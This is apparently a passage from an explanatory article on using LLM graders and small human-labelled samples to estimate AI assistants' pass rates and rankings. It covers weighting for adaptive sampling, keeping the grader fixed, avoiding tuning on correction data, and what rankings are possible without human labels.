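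| Pairs chosen to find the best model, votes only | 52% |
| The same choice of pairs, votes plus automatic grades | 74% |

The "human" votes came from another AI model that scores responses, because the dataset had no human preferences between pairs. Automatic graders may agree with that model more than they would with people, so the increase from 52% to 74% could be smaller with real human votes.

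Adaptive labelling requires giving more weight to rarely chosen items, as Pinterest does for its risk-based samples. Sargent and colleagues tested this with a policy that mostly compared models near the top of the ranking, using intervals designed to contain the true difference between two models 90% of the time. For the worst-affected pair, the intervals from their weighted method contained the true difference 88% of the time, compared with 0% for ordinary prediction-powered inference, which assumes that all items are equally likely to be chosen.

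The policy must also keep sampling every pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of selection falls towards zero, no well-behaved method can estimate its result at the usual rate of precision, unless the grader is perfect. In all their main simulations, the policy therefore chose a pair completely at random 10% of the time.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The human-labeled replies must be a random sample of the replies the shop wants to describe, or be weighted to correct for unequal chances of selection. If reviewers label only the replies that customers complained about, and the grader is too lenient on those but accurate on the rest, the correction will make the estimated overall pass rate far too low.

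The grader and the replies also have to stay the same while the shop collects both kinds of label. If the grader's provider updates the model on Wednesday, the difference measured on Monday's replies may be wrong for Friday's. The shop should keep the grader's version and prompt fixed, and draw a new human sample whenever it changes the grader or the assistant. A gradual change in customers' questions, for instance before Christmas, is also a reason to draw one.

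The shop should also avoid improving the grader on the same replies it uses for the correction. If someone reads the 20 replies that the grader wrongly passed and edits the prompt until the grader fails them, the grader will be more accurate on those 200 replies than on the other 10,000. Arawjo compares even small adjustments like this to p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until the result looks significant.

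Finally, the correction treats the human labels as the truth. If reviewers missed four in ten bad replies and never failed a good one, the corrected failure rate of 23% would correspond to a true rate of 38%, and the calculation would not reveal the error. This is a realistic concern for outputs that are hard to check, since unassisted experts in the study of research reports may have missed up to 47% of the planted errors. Some of the effort of collecting more human labels may be better spent on making them more accurate. Where more than one rating is reasonable, the corrected figure estimates how often the shop's reviewers would fail a reply, and other reviewers might produce a different figure.

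### With no human labels at all

A team with no human labels can still learn something from automatic grades if it makes assumptions about the grader. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia et al., 2025) works out what a team could learn from an unlimited number of automatic labels, assuming that the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every system and is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one.

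With pass-or-fail labels, the grader then ranks the systems correctly. Suppose it passes 85% of assistant A's replies and 80% of assistant B's. If it passes every good reply and half of the bad ones, then 70% of A's replies and 60% of B's are good. If it passes 90% of good replies and no bad ones, then 94% of A's replies and 89% of B's are good. A is better in both cases, but the shop can't tell from the automatic labels whether 6% or 30% of A's replies are bad.

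With three or more levels, even the order can be uncertain. Suppose the grader gives these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Assistant B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.1 |

If the grader is always right, B is better. But suppose it gives a 1 to a quarter of the replies that deserve a 2. A has far more of these replies, so the mistake lowers its score more, and the true averages are 2.2 for A and 2.13 for B. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and more automatic labels would not show which is right. Vossler and colleagues suggest stating assumptions about the grader's mistakes explicitly and checking how much the ranking changes when those assumptions change.

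The assumption of equal error rates can also easily fail. A grader that rewards length will make different mistakes for a wordy assistant and a terse one, as in Arawjo's example of the plainer feedback. A grader that favors its own outputs also breaks the assumption whenever it scores them. Vossler and colleagues show that a pass-or-fail ranking is still possible in that case if at least two graders score at least four systems, each grader is consistent about the others' outputs, and the analysis ignores the scores graders give their own outputs. However, a second grader doesn't help if both reward length, and the shop would need human labels to discover that they do.
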